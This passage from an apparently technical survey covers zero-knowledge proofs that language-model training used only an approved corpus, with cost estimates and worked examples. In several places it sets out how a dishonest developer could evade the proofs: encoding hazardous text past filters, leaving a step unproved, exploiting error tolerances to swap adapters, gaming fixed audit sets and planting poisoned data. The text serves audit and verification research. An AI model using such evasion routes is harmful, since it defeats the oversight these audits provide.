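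ZkAudit starts from data already in the model's input format, which for text means tokens. The blocklist check searches for strings of characters, so the developer would also need a proof that the tokens came from the text. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues leave preprocessing to other proofs, such as those generated by a zkVM.

### Poisoned data and other limits

ZkAudit keeps the model's weights secret but reveals its architecture, because the auditor must know what calculation the proof covers. A developer that sells access to a closed model may consider its architecture a trade secret, though revealing it wouldn't matter for a model with public weights.

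Using many proofs slightly weakens soundness, because a cheating developer only has to forge one. A run with D training items and T steps needs at most D + 4T hashes, commitments and proofs. With a billion documents, the security level falls from the 128 bits of ZkAudit's proof system to about 98. The version that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested needs public parameters generated from a secret. They reused parameters that more than 75 participants had jointly generated, which are safe if at least one participant was honest.

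A larger problem is that ZkAudit doesn't detect poisoned data, meaning items designed to give the model a hidden flaw. The proof shows that training used the committed items, whatever they contain. Later work often doesn't address this problem. For example, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the dataset is authentic and describes this assumption as consistent with the existing literature on proofs of training.

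The assumption matters in practice. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) attacked schemes that certify a model's accuracy or fairness on a fixed set of audit data. By engineering the training data, a developer could obtain a valid certificate of over 99 percent accuracy for a model that scored below 30 percent on fresh samples from the same distribution. They also designed a protocol template that meets stricter security definitions.

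This attack wouldn't make a filter statement false, because that statement covers every document in the corpus, not new data. But a developer could exploit the filter's blind spots in a similar way, by translating a hazardous protocol into a language the classifier handles poorly or encoding it with a simple cipher. The document would pass, and the model might still learn from it. A secret second classifier would make this riskier for the developer, but it may have the same blind spots.

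### Overlap with another dataset

An auditor may also want to check whether a corpus contains specific documents. A publisher could ask about its books, and a government could ask about papers it knows to be dangerous. *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) proposed a system for such questions shortly before ZkAudit. A trusted verifier, such as a government agency, first checks the dataset and the training. Copyright owners can then request a proof that a particular item is or isn't in the dataset. In a test on 50,000 training images, checking that 1,000 images were absent took 53 milliseconds with the hash function SHA-256, and checking that 1,000 were present took 17 seconds.

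Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, combines an overlap test with a proof of training. In its main example, a bank suspects that a company has trained a model on stolen customer records, but can't show the records to an auditor without breaching privacy law. The protocol has four steps:

1. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records in the form of a zero-knowledge set. This allows it to prove later that any given item is or isn't in the set, without revealing the other items.
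2. The company publishes a commitment to each of its training records, and a second group of commitments to the columns of the same table (all the ages, for example).
3. The company trains its model and proves each gradient step, using the column commitments.
4. The bank looks up each of the company's record commitments in its own set and sends the auditor a proof that the record is present or absent.

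The bank and the company compute record commitments the same way, without randomness, so the same record always produces the same 48-byte value. The auditor learns which training records belong to the bank but doesn't see their contents.

Each proof of membership is about 20 kilobytes and takes 4.5 milliseconds to check, regardless of the size of the dataset. If a government used this method to compare a secret list of dangerous papers with a billion documents, the proofs would take up about 20 terabytes. Checking them on a single processor thread would take more than 52 days, because proofs of absence are slower to check than proofs of membership. The proof of training is much further from the scale of a language model. Sharma tested it on linear and logistic regression with at most 256 records of 23 numbers each, for which proving one step took about 3 seconds.

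The protocol also has a serious gap, which Sharma acknowledges. It doesn't prove that the record commitments and the column commitments describe the same table, so a dishonest company could train on stolen records and submit commitments to innocent ones for the overlap test. Sharma proposes closing the gap with a further proof that the two groups of commitments agree at a random position, but hasn't built it.

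If commitments to web text used no randomness, anyone could also test whether the corpus contains a particular public page. The developer could prevent this with randomised commitments and a second, private hash, as for deduplication. But any test based on exact matches misses a copy that differs by even one comma. ZkAudit's copyright audit can catch altered copies because it compares features extracted by a neural network, but it requires a proof of that network's computation for every item.

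Other systems attest to a dataset's properties through a party or device that the auditor trusts, rather than through a zero-knowledge proof. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method in which the developer splits its data into two shares and sends each to a server run by a different company. Neither server can read the data alone, but together they can calculate a property such as the ratio of men to women. In *Laminator* (2024), secure hardware calculates the property and signs the result together with a hash of the dataset. A developer could run a hazard filter this way with far less computation than a proof requires, but the auditor would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and assume that nobody had extracted the signing key.

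## Proving every gradient step

ZkAudit produces a separate proof for every gradient step, so a longer training run gives the auditor more proofs to store and check. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024) also covers every step but leaves the auditor with one proof of fixed size. So far, researchers have applied proofs of full training only to small models.

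### What a gradient step adds to inference

In a forward pass, each layer multiplies its input A by its weights W to produce an output Z. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient of the error with respect to each value. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, list the equations that a proof has to cover for a simple network. If G is the gradient for Z, each layer needs two more matrix products (ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places):

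gradient for W = Aᵀ · G

gradient for A = G · Wᵀ

For each layer, the backward pass computes one gradient to update the weights and another to pass to the previous layer. It therefore takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a whole training step takes about three times as much as inference.

A model with two weights shows all the parts of a gradient step. It computes z = w₁·x, applies ReLU to get h, and predicts p = w₂·h. Let w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and x = 3, with a correct answer of y = 26. The model predicts 6, which is 20 too low. The error measure is half the squared difference between p and y, so its gradient with respect to p is p − y. The step size is 1/60, which avoids rounding. In the table, m is the absolute value of z, and s is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative.

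| Part of the step | Constraint | Values |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | w₁ · x = z | 2 · 3 = 6 |
| Sign and size of z | m · (2s − 1) = z, with s either 0 or 1 and m ≥ 0 | 6 · 1 = 6 |
| ReLU | m · s = h | 6 · 1 = 6 |
| Second layer | w₂ · h = p | 1 · 6 = 6 |
| Error | p − y = e | 6 − 26 = −20 |
| Gradient for w₂ | e · h = g₂ | −20 · 6 = −120 |
| Gradient for h | e · w₂ = a | −20 · 1 = −20 |
| Back through ReLU | a · s = b | −20 · 1 = −20 |
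| Gradient for w₁ | b · x = g₁ | −20 · 3 = −60 |
| Update of w₁ | 60 · (w₁ − w₁′) = g₁ | 60 · (2 − 3) = −60 |
| Update of w₂ | 60 · (w₂ − w₂′) = g₂ | 60 · (1 − 3) = −120 |

Both weights become 3, and the model now predicts 27, which is only 1 too high.

The proof needs every row. Without the error row, for example, a dishonest developer could choose any value for e while satisfying all the other constraints, and so steer the weights in ways that the data doesn't justify. Sharma found and fixed this omission in a verifier for linear regression. In a language model, the correct answer is the next token of the same text, so the proof has to take both x and y from the retained corpus.

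The update rows are longer in practice. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first average by the square root of the second. So each weight needs a square root, a division and several roundings at every step. Beam's pretraining updated 501.3 billion weights about 473,000 times, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ weight updates in total.

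Finally, the proof has to link the new weights and the optimiser's averages to the next step. The developer therefore has to commit to new weights at every step, whereas a developer that proves inference commits only once. These repeated commitments can add a lot of time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves most weights fixed. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, committing to the fixed weights took 156 to 554 seconds, while proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds.

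Training also requires more memory, because the prover must account for every gradient as well as every value from the forward pass. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates 2.9 terabytes in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

### Logistic regression

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues introduced the formal definition of a zero-knowledge proof of training and applied it to logistic regression. Logistic regression is a simple model that adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability.

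Garg and colleagues combined two kinds of proof. For steps such as rounding, the prover simulates several parties doing the calculation together, each holding only a share of every number. The prover commits to a record of what each party saw, and the auditor inspects a few of these records at random. The inspected records reveal nothing about the data, but they would probably expose a false calculation. This method handles rounding with little extra work, but its proofs grow with the size of the computation, so Garg and colleagues used techniques from SNARKs for the additions and multiplications.

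Garg and colleagues tested the system on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, totaling 4 gigabytes. Ordinary training took about 1 second. The prover took 518 seconds to prove the training and another 3,690 seconds to prove checks on the data, which the developer could reuse for a second model. Proving therefore took more than 4,000 times as long as ordinary training, not counting a preparatory phase that they didn't time. Part of the slowdown comes from the arithmetic, since training in a 128-bit field took 11.5 seconds even without a proof. The proof was under 350 megabytes, and the auditor needed less than half a minute to check it.

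The prover can also load intermediate values from disk as it needs them. An earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model ran out of memory with only 2,000 records.

### zkDL and the order of the layers

Later in 2023, zkDL extended proofs of training to neural networks with about 10 million parameters. Its method for ReLU, called zkReLU, uses the same m and s as the table. The auditor picks a random number r, which merges the three ReLU equations into one:

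(z − m·(2s − 1)) + r·(h − m·s) + r²·(b − a·s) = 0

If any of the three brackets is nonzero, the equation fails for almost every r. The prover also commits to the binary digits of the values, which fixes the sign. If a cheating prover set s to 0 in the example, h and b would both be 0, and the training example would leave both weights unchanged. But m would then have to be −6, which the digits of a non-negative number cannot represent.

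These commitments also let the prover depart from the GKR protocol's layer-by-layer order. Once the prover has committed to the values on both sides of every ReLU, each layer's matrix products become separate claims. It can then stack products of the same shape from different layers and training steps and prove them in a single sumcheck, which needs one more round each time the stack doubles in size.

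Sun and colleagues measured the effect on a fully connected image classifier with eight hidden layers, using an A100 GPU and batches of 64 images. All figures are averages per training step.

| Training steps proved together | Proving time | Commitments and proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, layer by layer | 49 s | 835 kB | 46 s |
| One, layers stacked | 6.2 s | 282 kB | 6.3 s |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 62 kB | 0.84 s |
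| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.19 s |

Beyond 16 steps, proving gets no faster because the GPU's memory is full, but the proof keeps shrinking. Batch size hardly affects proving time, probably because this network has far more weights than values to compute for each batch. With 16 images per batch instead of 64, proving took 0.85 seconds.

zkDL still leaves the auditor with more work as the run gets longer, unless the developer stacks all the steps of the run, which would mean keeping the weights from every one of them. It is also some way from a language model. ReLU is the only nonlinear function it covers, and the test network used a squared error, which avoids softmax.

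### Kaizen and recursive composition

Kaizen proves each iteration (one gradient step on one batch) with a version of GKR optimised for gradient descent. In outline, such a proof starts with a claim about the new weights at a random point. Sumcheck turns this into claims about the old weights and the gradients, then works back through the backward and forward passes. The proof ends with claims about the old weights and the training data, which the auditor can check against the commitments.

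Recursive composition then joins the steps. The first proof shows that step 1 was correct. The second shows that step 2 was correct and that an auditor would accept the first proof. The third does the same for step 3 and the second proof, and so on. The auditor only has to check the last proof, because it could not exist if any earlier step had been incorrect. The developer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance, so in principle it could continue the same chain through midtraining.

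The prover has to write the auditor's checks as constraints and prove them again at every iteration. To reduce this work, Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed polynomial commitments that the prover can aggregate. They report that Kaizen is 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs and uses at most 1/224 as much memory.

Kaizen was tested on a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. In the February 2024 version of the Kaizen paper, proving each iteration took 22 minutes, or more than 80 seconds per image. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however many iterations it covers.

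An auditor who is allowed to see the data can simply repeat the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to do this despite small rounding differences between GPUs. For VGG-11 with the same batch size, training and auditing together took 6 seconds per iteration, while Kaizen's proof took 220 times as long. But 6 seconds is slow for such a small network, so Kaizen's proof probably takes much more than 220 times as long as ordinary training.

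Later work has made recursive proofs faster without reaching much larger models. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the training of a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one item at a time. Because the network uses the same weights at each position, the proof has to cover the gradient contributions from every position. SUMMER uses lookup arguments for softmax and for tanh, another nonlinear function. For a character-level model with 12 million parameters, proving took 70.1 seconds per iteration, and the auditor could check the 165-kilobyte proof in 20 milliseconds. Proving was about 19 times faster per iteration than in Kaizen, although the two models do different amounts of work per iteration.

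The systems that reach billions of parameters prove only part of the weight updates. In their November 2026 review, Xia and colleagues list two systems that prove every part of a training step, and both are for LoRA. They also list a system that proves a developer limited each example's gradient and added noise to protect privacy, but it reaches only 11.2 million parameters.

### The cost of a whole run

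Recursion makes the proof easier for the auditor to check, but the developer must still prove every step. The table shows what each system would need to prove 473,000 steps, the length of Beam's pretraining, on the small models used in its tests. The networks, batches and machines differ, so the proving times are only a rough guide to scale.

| System | Developer's proving time | Data sent to the auditor | Auditor's checking time |
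|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, layer by layer | 268 days | 395 GB | 252 days |
| zkDL, 1,024 steps together | 4.7 days | 4.1 GB | 25 hours |
| Kaizen | 20 years | 1.36 MB | 0.1 s |
| SUMMER | 1 year | 165 kB | 0.02 s |

Beam has about 50,000 times as many weights as these models, and each of its batches contains about 50 million tokens. The developer's total work for a run of T steps and N tokens is roughly

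T · (work on the weights) + N · (work on one token)

The first term covers committing to the new weights and proving the optimiser's updates, and the second covers the forward and backward passes. Larger batches reduce only the first term, because training on the same text then takes fewer steps.

For a run like Beam's, the second term is much larger. At the rate of the largest LoRA model above, committing to 501.3 billion weights would take an A100 about six hours. Doing this at every step would take 2.8 million GPU-hours, less than the roughly 4 million that Beam's pretraining took. Committing to the gradients and the optimiser's averages too would roughly quadruple this. Proving the forward and backward passes would take much longer. If someone built a training prover with the same overhead as the fastest forward-pass systems, 41 to 93 times, it would need 160 to 380 million GPU-hours,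 or three to seven years on Beam's original 6,144 GPUs. Even for LoRA, Xia and colleagues put the overhead at about 1,000 times.

Combining the proofs for each step into one adds little to the total proving time. In Akgül and colleagues' LoRA system, proving 10,000 steps at 16.8 seconds each takes about 47 hours, and combining the proofs takes another 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. A faster recursion method would therefore hardly reduce the developer's total proving time.

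The developer could finish sooner by proving many steps in parallel on different machines. The total work would stay the same, but each machine would need the weights from the start of its step. At two bytes per weight, Beam's weights take up about a terabyte, so saving them at every step would require about 470 petabytes, even without the optimiser's averages. The developer could instead save them occasionally and rerun the steps in between, which takes little compute compared with proving.

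A rerun must reproduce the original numbers exactly, or the proofs will not link together. Integer arithmetic guarantees this, but developers train frontier models in floating point, where the result depends on the order in which a GPU adds numbers. To use a system like Kaizen, a developer would have to run all of pretraining in the prover's fixed-point arithmetic. If the developer trained in floating point and then proved a fixed-point version, small differences would build up over hundreds of thousands of steps, and the proof would end at different weights from the ones the developer released. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this mismatch acceptable for inference but not for training.

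## Binding fine-tuning steps to a committed corpus

A developer can prove that it computed a gradient step correctly and still have used text from outside the retained corpus. To rule this out, the proof of each step has to show where the batch came from. Akgül and colleagues designed the Verifiable Fine-Tuning protocol to do this. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters but doesn't tie them to a dataset. Both systems train only a small set of added weights, which reduces the work of proving each step.

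### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices. Where the model would use a d × k matrix W, it now uses

W′ = W + B·A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 26.2 million weights, while A and B with a rank of 8 have 81,920 in total, or 0.3 percent as many.

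Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, derive the gradients that the proof has to cover. If G is the gradient for W′, then

gradient for B = G · Aᵀ

gradient for A = Bᵀ · G

Freezing W lets the prover commit to those weights once, instead of committing to billions of new weights and optimiser averages after every step. The prover also skips the weight gradients of the frozen matrices, which make up about half of the backward pass. A step therefore takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, instead of three times as much.

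LoRA can't save much more than this, because the text still has to pass through every frozen layer and the error has to pass back through them. These passes take up most of the proving time. In *VeriLoRA* (2026), the final version of the paper, proving one fine-tuning step for OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, took 249 seconds, of which the weight update took less than 0.2 seconds.

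### Committing to the documents

Verifiable Fine-Tuning has five stages: the developer commits to its data, samples batches, proves each update and aggregates the proofs, and the auditor verifies the result. In the first stage, the developer builds a Merkle tree over the training examples. Each leaf is a hash of an example together with its source, licence, preprocessing code and policy tags. The developer also publishes hashes of the initial weights and of a manifest, which lists the eligibility rules, sampling method, adapted layers, optimiser settings and permitted approximation errors. A public registry can record the Merkle root and both hashes before training starts.

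Suppose the retained corpus has eight documents, D1 to D8, and each step trains on two of them. To show that D3 is in the corpus, the developer supplies the hash of D4, the combined hash of D1 and D2, and the combined hash of D5 to D8. For a batch of D3 and D6, it supplies the corresponding hashes for each document.

The proof also has to hash the text that the training step uses. Otherwise, the developer could show a valid path for D3 and train on something else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 75 constraints per hash, so a path takes 225 constraints in the eight-document tree and 2,250 in a tree of a billion documents. If each hash takes in eight tokens, hashing the text of a 2,048-token document takes 256 hashes, or 19,200 constraints. A batch of 64 such documents from a billion-document corpus would need about 1.4 million constraints for the paths and text together.

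Proving membership is a small part of the work even for a very large run. Beam's pretraining text would fill about 1.45 billion sequences of 16,384 tokens. At one million constraints per second on each GPU, the rate Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, proving membership for all of them would take about 63,000 GPU-hours. The earlier estimate for proving the forward and backward passes was 160 to 380 million GPU-hours.

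Documents next to each other in the tree can share part of their paths. A batch of D3 and D4 takes only three hash computations above the leaves, instead of six. If the developer arranges the tree in training order, each batch needs only one path.

### Public and private sampling

In public sampling, a program turns a seed and a step number into the positions of the documents for that step. If the seed gives the order 6, 3, 8, 1, 5, 2, 7, 4, the first step trains on D6 and D3, the second on D8 and D1, and so on. The auditor runs the same program and checks that each step's proof refers to the right leaves.

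The auditor sees positions and leaf hashes but no text. However, a developer with a confidential corpus would need to add a secret random string to the leaves, a step Akgül and colleagues don't describe.

In private sampling, the positions stay secret too, because the developer proves each document's membership in zero knowledge. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, this raised the proving time from 16.8 to 17.9 seconds per step, which adds about 17 milliseconds per document with their standard batch of 64. They also trained a classifier to tell from the proofs whether a document was in a hidden batch, and it did no better than chance.

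The developer can also prove that it stayed within quotas, such as a maximum number of medical examples per epoch (one pass through the data). A quota of zero for documents that failed a hazard filter would have the same effect as removing them. But the proof counts documents by the tags that the developer wrote in their leaves. If the developer tagged a nerve agent recipe as general text, the quota proof would still pass, so the developer also needs the filter proof.

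### Fixing the order

Membership proofs alone let the developer choose which approved documents to train on at each step. In the example, it could train on D3 in all four steps. With a larger corpus, it could repeat borderline documents thousands of times. Each step's proof must therefore show that the hidden positions follow a fixed order.

A seed fixes the order, but as in ZkAudit, the developer must not be able to choose it freely. In Akgül and colleagues' scheme, the seed is published in public sampling and kept secret in private sampling, but the developer appears to choose it in both. Eight documents can form only 2,520 sequences of four pairs, so a developer could try them all. A real corpus has too many possible orders for that, but the developer could still search through millions of seeds.

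ZkAudit's remedy would work here too. It uses random bits that a public source releases after the developer has committed to its data. To keep the order private as well, the developer can commit to a secret number along with the corpus and use a hash of that number and the public bits as the seed.

### Accounting for every step

Hashes of the weights link each step's proof to the next. With four steps, the hashes are h₀ to h₄. The developer aggregates the proofs by recursive composition, first for each epoch and then for the whole run. The auditor checks the final proof against the published commitments and the hash of the released weights.

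Suppose the third step has no proof. The second proof ends at h₂ and the fourth starts at h₃. Both are valid, but nothing shows how the developer got from one set of weights to the other. The developer could have spent a month training other adapters (the matrices A and B) on hazardous documents, used their hash as h₃, and proved the fourth step from there. The released model would contain what those adapters learned, even though every proved step used approved text. Similarly, if a developer proved all but one of Beam's roughly 473,000 steps, it could still replace all the weights at the unproved step.

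Any other operation that changes the weights needs a proof too. Developers may average several versions of a model, merge adapters into the frozen weights or round the weights to fewer bits before release. The proofs have to cover each of these operations, linking the weights after the last proved step to the hash of the released weights.

Random checks can't fully replace proving every step. Akgül and colleagues simulated federated training with 200 participants, each training on their own data. Checking 10 percent of the participants' steps had a more than 99 percent chance of detecting tampering within two rounds. However, a 10 percent check would miss a single bad step nine times out of ten. A developer that proves only some steps needs other evidence about the rest, such as the network observations that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.

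Another option is to limit how much an unproved step can change the model. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) introduces proofs that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base only by an update that is small, low-rank or confined to a few weights. Such a proof could limit how far the weights moved between h₂ and h₃. But it wouldn't show which text the weights were trained on, and adapters trained on hazardous documents are also low-rank.

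Akgül and colleagues define the hash in two ways, first as a hash of the current weights, then as a hash of the previous hash, the latest update and the step's settings. Under the second definition, someone who downloads the model can't recompute the final hash from the weights alone, so the developer would need a further proof that the released weights match it.

### An unproved base model

A fine-tuning proof takes the initial weights as given. Their hash identifies the base model but doesn't show what text its developer used in pretraining. If the base model learned from hazardous documents, fine-tuning on approved ones may not remove that knowledge. LoRA also leaves the base weights unchanged, so a user who receives the adapters as a separate file can run the base model without them.

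A developer can prove that its own fine-tuning used only approved text even if pretraining can't be verified. This could be useful if the auditor already trusts the base model. For example, a company that adapts one of the filtered Deep Ignorance models could show that it didn't add biothreat text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues conclude that nothing downstream is verifiable if pretraining isn't, which is right for a claim about everything the model has learned. To prove that claim, the last hash of each stage has to equal the first hash of the next, from pretraining through release.

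### What the two systems achieved

The table compares the largest model in Liao and colleagues' tests with the default configuration of Verifiable Fine-Tuning.

| | VeriLoRA | Verifiable Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OPT-13B | Not named |
| Hardware | One A100 GPU | Server with up to four 80-gigabyte GPUs |
| Text in one step | One sample | 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens |
| Adapted matrices | One per layer, in attention | Attention and feed-forward |
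| Update rule | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
| Proving time per step | 249 s | 16.8 s |
| Checking time per step | 3.73 s | 0.008 s |
| Proof tied to a committed dataset | No | Yes |
| Proof of the whole run | No | 4.1 MB, 0.18 s to check |
| Effect on the model | Not reported | Perplexity 2.2 percent higher |

VeriLoRA's proving time of 249 seconds is for a batch of only one sample and excludes the 554 seconds it took to commit to the weights. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of samples, a step with 64 samples would take 4.4 hours.

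In Liao and colleagues' measurements of VeriLoRA on a 3-billion-parameter model, a fine-tuning step took 0.89 seconds without a proof and 122 seconds to prove, which is 137 times as long. This gap is smaller than the slowdown of about three orders of magnitude that they describe. The overhead would probably be higher with larger batches, because ordinary training uses a GPU more efficiently when it processes many samples at once.

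VeriLoRA also relies on approximations, such as rescaling inputs that are too large for its lookup tables. Liao and colleagues don't measure how this affects the fine-tuned model.

The written protocol may also have a gap, because it lists proofs for every transformer layer and the weight update but none for the calculation that compares the model's predictions with the correct tokens and produces the first gradient. Unless VeriLoRA's software proves this calculation, the system has the same weakness that Sharma fixed in the linear regression verifier.

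VeriLoRA commits to the base weights and the initial adapters but not to a dataset, so its proof shows only that some text produced the update. A developer could add the membership proofs from Verifiable Fine-Tuning with little added overhead.

### Testing the evidence for Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, by Akgül and colleagues, reports much faster proofs than Liao and colleagues do, but its experiments give weak support for those speeds. The paper doesn't name the base model or give its size. If each proof covers the full batch of 64 sequences, the system handles about 468,000 tokens per minute. FlashProve, published a year later, handles 6,600 tokens per minute on one GPU and proves only the forward pass. At FlashProve's speed per parameter, four GPUs could match Verifiable Fine-Tuning's rate only on a model with about half a billion parameters.

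The proving time also rises suspiciously fast with the LoRA rank, from 16.8 seconds at rank 8 to 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Adapters usually make up about 1% of a model's weights, so doubling their size should barely change the proving time if the proof also covers the frozen layers. Akgül and colleagues' formula for the number of constraints counts the adapters and the attention checks but leaves out the frozen layers' matrix products, so their proofs may skip most of the model's computation. If so, a developer could invent the frozen layers' outputs and use them to steer the adapters.

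Some of Akgül and colleagues' numbers are inconsistent. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but they describe an epoch as 10,000 steps. Their quotas allow a total of 15,600 examples per epoch, far fewer than either step count would use, yet they report no violations. The quotas may apply only to a separate test corpus. The paper mentions published seeds, scripts and software containers but doesn't link to them, and its reference list gives the wrong author names for Kaizen.

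In tests, the proofs failed immediately when the learning rate or an optimiser constant was changed during a run. But the tolerance for approximation errors leaves room for a different attack. Each updated weight may differ from the correct value by up to the sum of the permitted softmax error and the rounding error, which is at least 0.003 by default. AdamW typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, and a common learning rate for LoRA is 0.0001. The tolerance would then be at least 30 times the size of a typical honest update.

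A dishonest developer could use this leeway at every step. Adapter weights are usually well below 1, but over 10,000 steps the developer could move any of them by up to 30 in either direction. It could gradually replace the approved adapters with ones trained on hazardous text, and every proof would still pass. An exact rounding rule like ZkAudit's would prevent this, because it would allow only one value for each updated weight.

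## Proofs about the finished model

A proof that follows training step by step takes more work the longer the run. Three systems avoid this by proving something about the final weights instead. zkLLMPoT proves how well a model predicts text that the auditor chose. Optimum vicinity proves that a simple model is close to the best possible fit to its data, and ZKPROV links a model's answers to a dataset that an authority has signed.

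### Testing a committed model

The name zkLLMPoT refers to proofs of training, but the system leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser. The developer proves the statement

v = L(f(θ, S))

Here θ is the committed weights, S is a set of token sequences from the auditor, f is the model's forward pass and L is a scoring function. The usual score is the loss, which adds up −ln(p) for every token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The protocol has eight steps:

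1. The auditor fixes the scoring function and a range of acceptable scores, and the developer writes the model's computation as constraints.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and commits to the score and the intermediate values.
5. Working back from the last layer, the developer proves each layer's computation with sumcheck and lookup arguments.
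6. The auditor checks that the claims about neighbouring layers match.
7. The auditor checks the remaining claims against the commitments and the test sequences, and recomputes the lookup tables. A developer who could choose the tables could change the model's nonlinear functions.
8. The auditor accepts if every check passes and the score is in the range.

The auditor can use other scores, such as the difference in loss between two groups of texts or the loss on examples of refusals, without changing the rest of the proof.

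### Why the commitment comes first

If the auditor sent the test sequences before the developer committed to the weights, the developer could train a model to do well only on those sequences. Luck and colleagues show how easily this works with a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose an insurer wants to deny as many claims as possible and knows the auditor will test a valid $5,000 claim. It adds this claim to its training data with the correct label, "approve", along with claims for $4,999 and $5,001 labelled "deny". If the insurer does this for every feature of every test claim, the tree classifies all the test claims correctly and denies nearly all others.

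A proof of training doesn't prevent this, because the insurer did train the tree on the committed data. Comparing the training data with the test data may not help either, since the insurer can add more copies of the test claims until the averages match closely enough to pass a standard statistical test.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are open to attack as designed. The papers describing the other three don't specify when the developer sees the test data, but they suggest using public datasets, which a developer could train on in advance. The proofs are sound, but they certify the model's behaviour only on one fixed dataset, not on new data.

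The remedy is the order that zkLLMPoT uses, with the added condition that the auditor draws the test data at random from the population it cares about. Luck and colleagues calculate how many examples this takes. Suppose the auditor wants a model's error rate to be at most t. It tests n random examples and accepts an error rate of up to t + δ. The chance of accepting a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ is then at most

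2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 examples and a δ of 2 percentage points, this is less than 1 in 1,000. Halving δ takes four times as many examples.

The same formula works for a test of hazardous knowledge. An auditor could set a target of 36 percent, just above what the filtered Deep Ignorance models scored when shown the answer options, and accept scores of up to 38 percent on 10,000 new questions. A model that passed would almost certainly have a true score of no more than 40 percent, below the unfiltered model's 43 percent. But the developer sees the questions during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones each time. Writing thousands of new questions about biological weapons would be slow, and the questions might themselves be hazardous. Luck and colleagues suggest that multi-party computation could keep the test data hidden, with additional overhead.

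### What the timings cover

The table shows zkLLMPoT's figures for one sequence of 512 tokens.

| Model | Committing to the weights | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |

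For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving would take 131 seconds. Committing to the weights would take about half an hour, but the developer can reuse that commitment in later audits.

These figures are estimates rather than measurements of complete proofs. The researchers timed each type of operation separately on a 40-gigabyte A100 GPU, using made-up numbers in arrays of the right size, and added up the times according to how often each model uses the operation. For the comparison across model sizes, including the 13-billion-parameter figure, they estimated the times for nonlinear functions from measurements at other sizes. The developer must also commit to the intermediate values in every audit, and the paper gives no separate time for this. Softmax takes more than half of the proving time for the models in the table, and its share would grow with longer sequences.

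At 41 to 59 seconds each, separate proofs for 10,000 questions would take one GPU five to seven days. That is practical, and packing several short questions into each sequence would shorten the time. Faster systems for proving forward passes could run the same audit. FlashProve, for example, handles about ten times as many tokens per minute on a much larger model, although on a newer GPU.

### What a test says about the training data

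A low loss on ordinary text doesn't show whether the developer also trained on hazardous documents. A high loss on hazardous text is more informative, but the model may have been trained on a document once and retained little of it. The developer may also have trained on hazardous text and then trained the model to do badly on it. Testing the model with new questions doesn't reveal this, because it would do badly on those too. Whether the developer filtered the data or suppressed the knowledge afterward matters for a model with public weights, because filtering withstands fine-tuning much better than earlier post-training safeguards did.

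Loss is also an imprecise measure of what a model was trained on. zkLLMPoT cites experiments in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. But a few hundred hazardous documents in a corpus of billions might have no visible effect on the average loss.

An auditor can check whether a particular document was in the training data by measuring the model's loss on that document alone. An unusually low loss suggests that the model memorised the document, but the model may have seen the same passages quoted elsewhere. Sharma notes that such a test gives only probabilistic evidence. It can cast doubt on a developer's claim to have excluded a document, but it cannot prove the claim. The zkLLMPoT paper warns against treating its certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

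However, a test of the finished model can reveal a failure that a filter proof would miss. If the filter let through a large amount of hazardous text, every filter proof would still be valid, but the model would probably do well on hazard questions. For a model with public weights, such as Beam, the auditor can download it and run this test without any proof.

### Models with a single optimum

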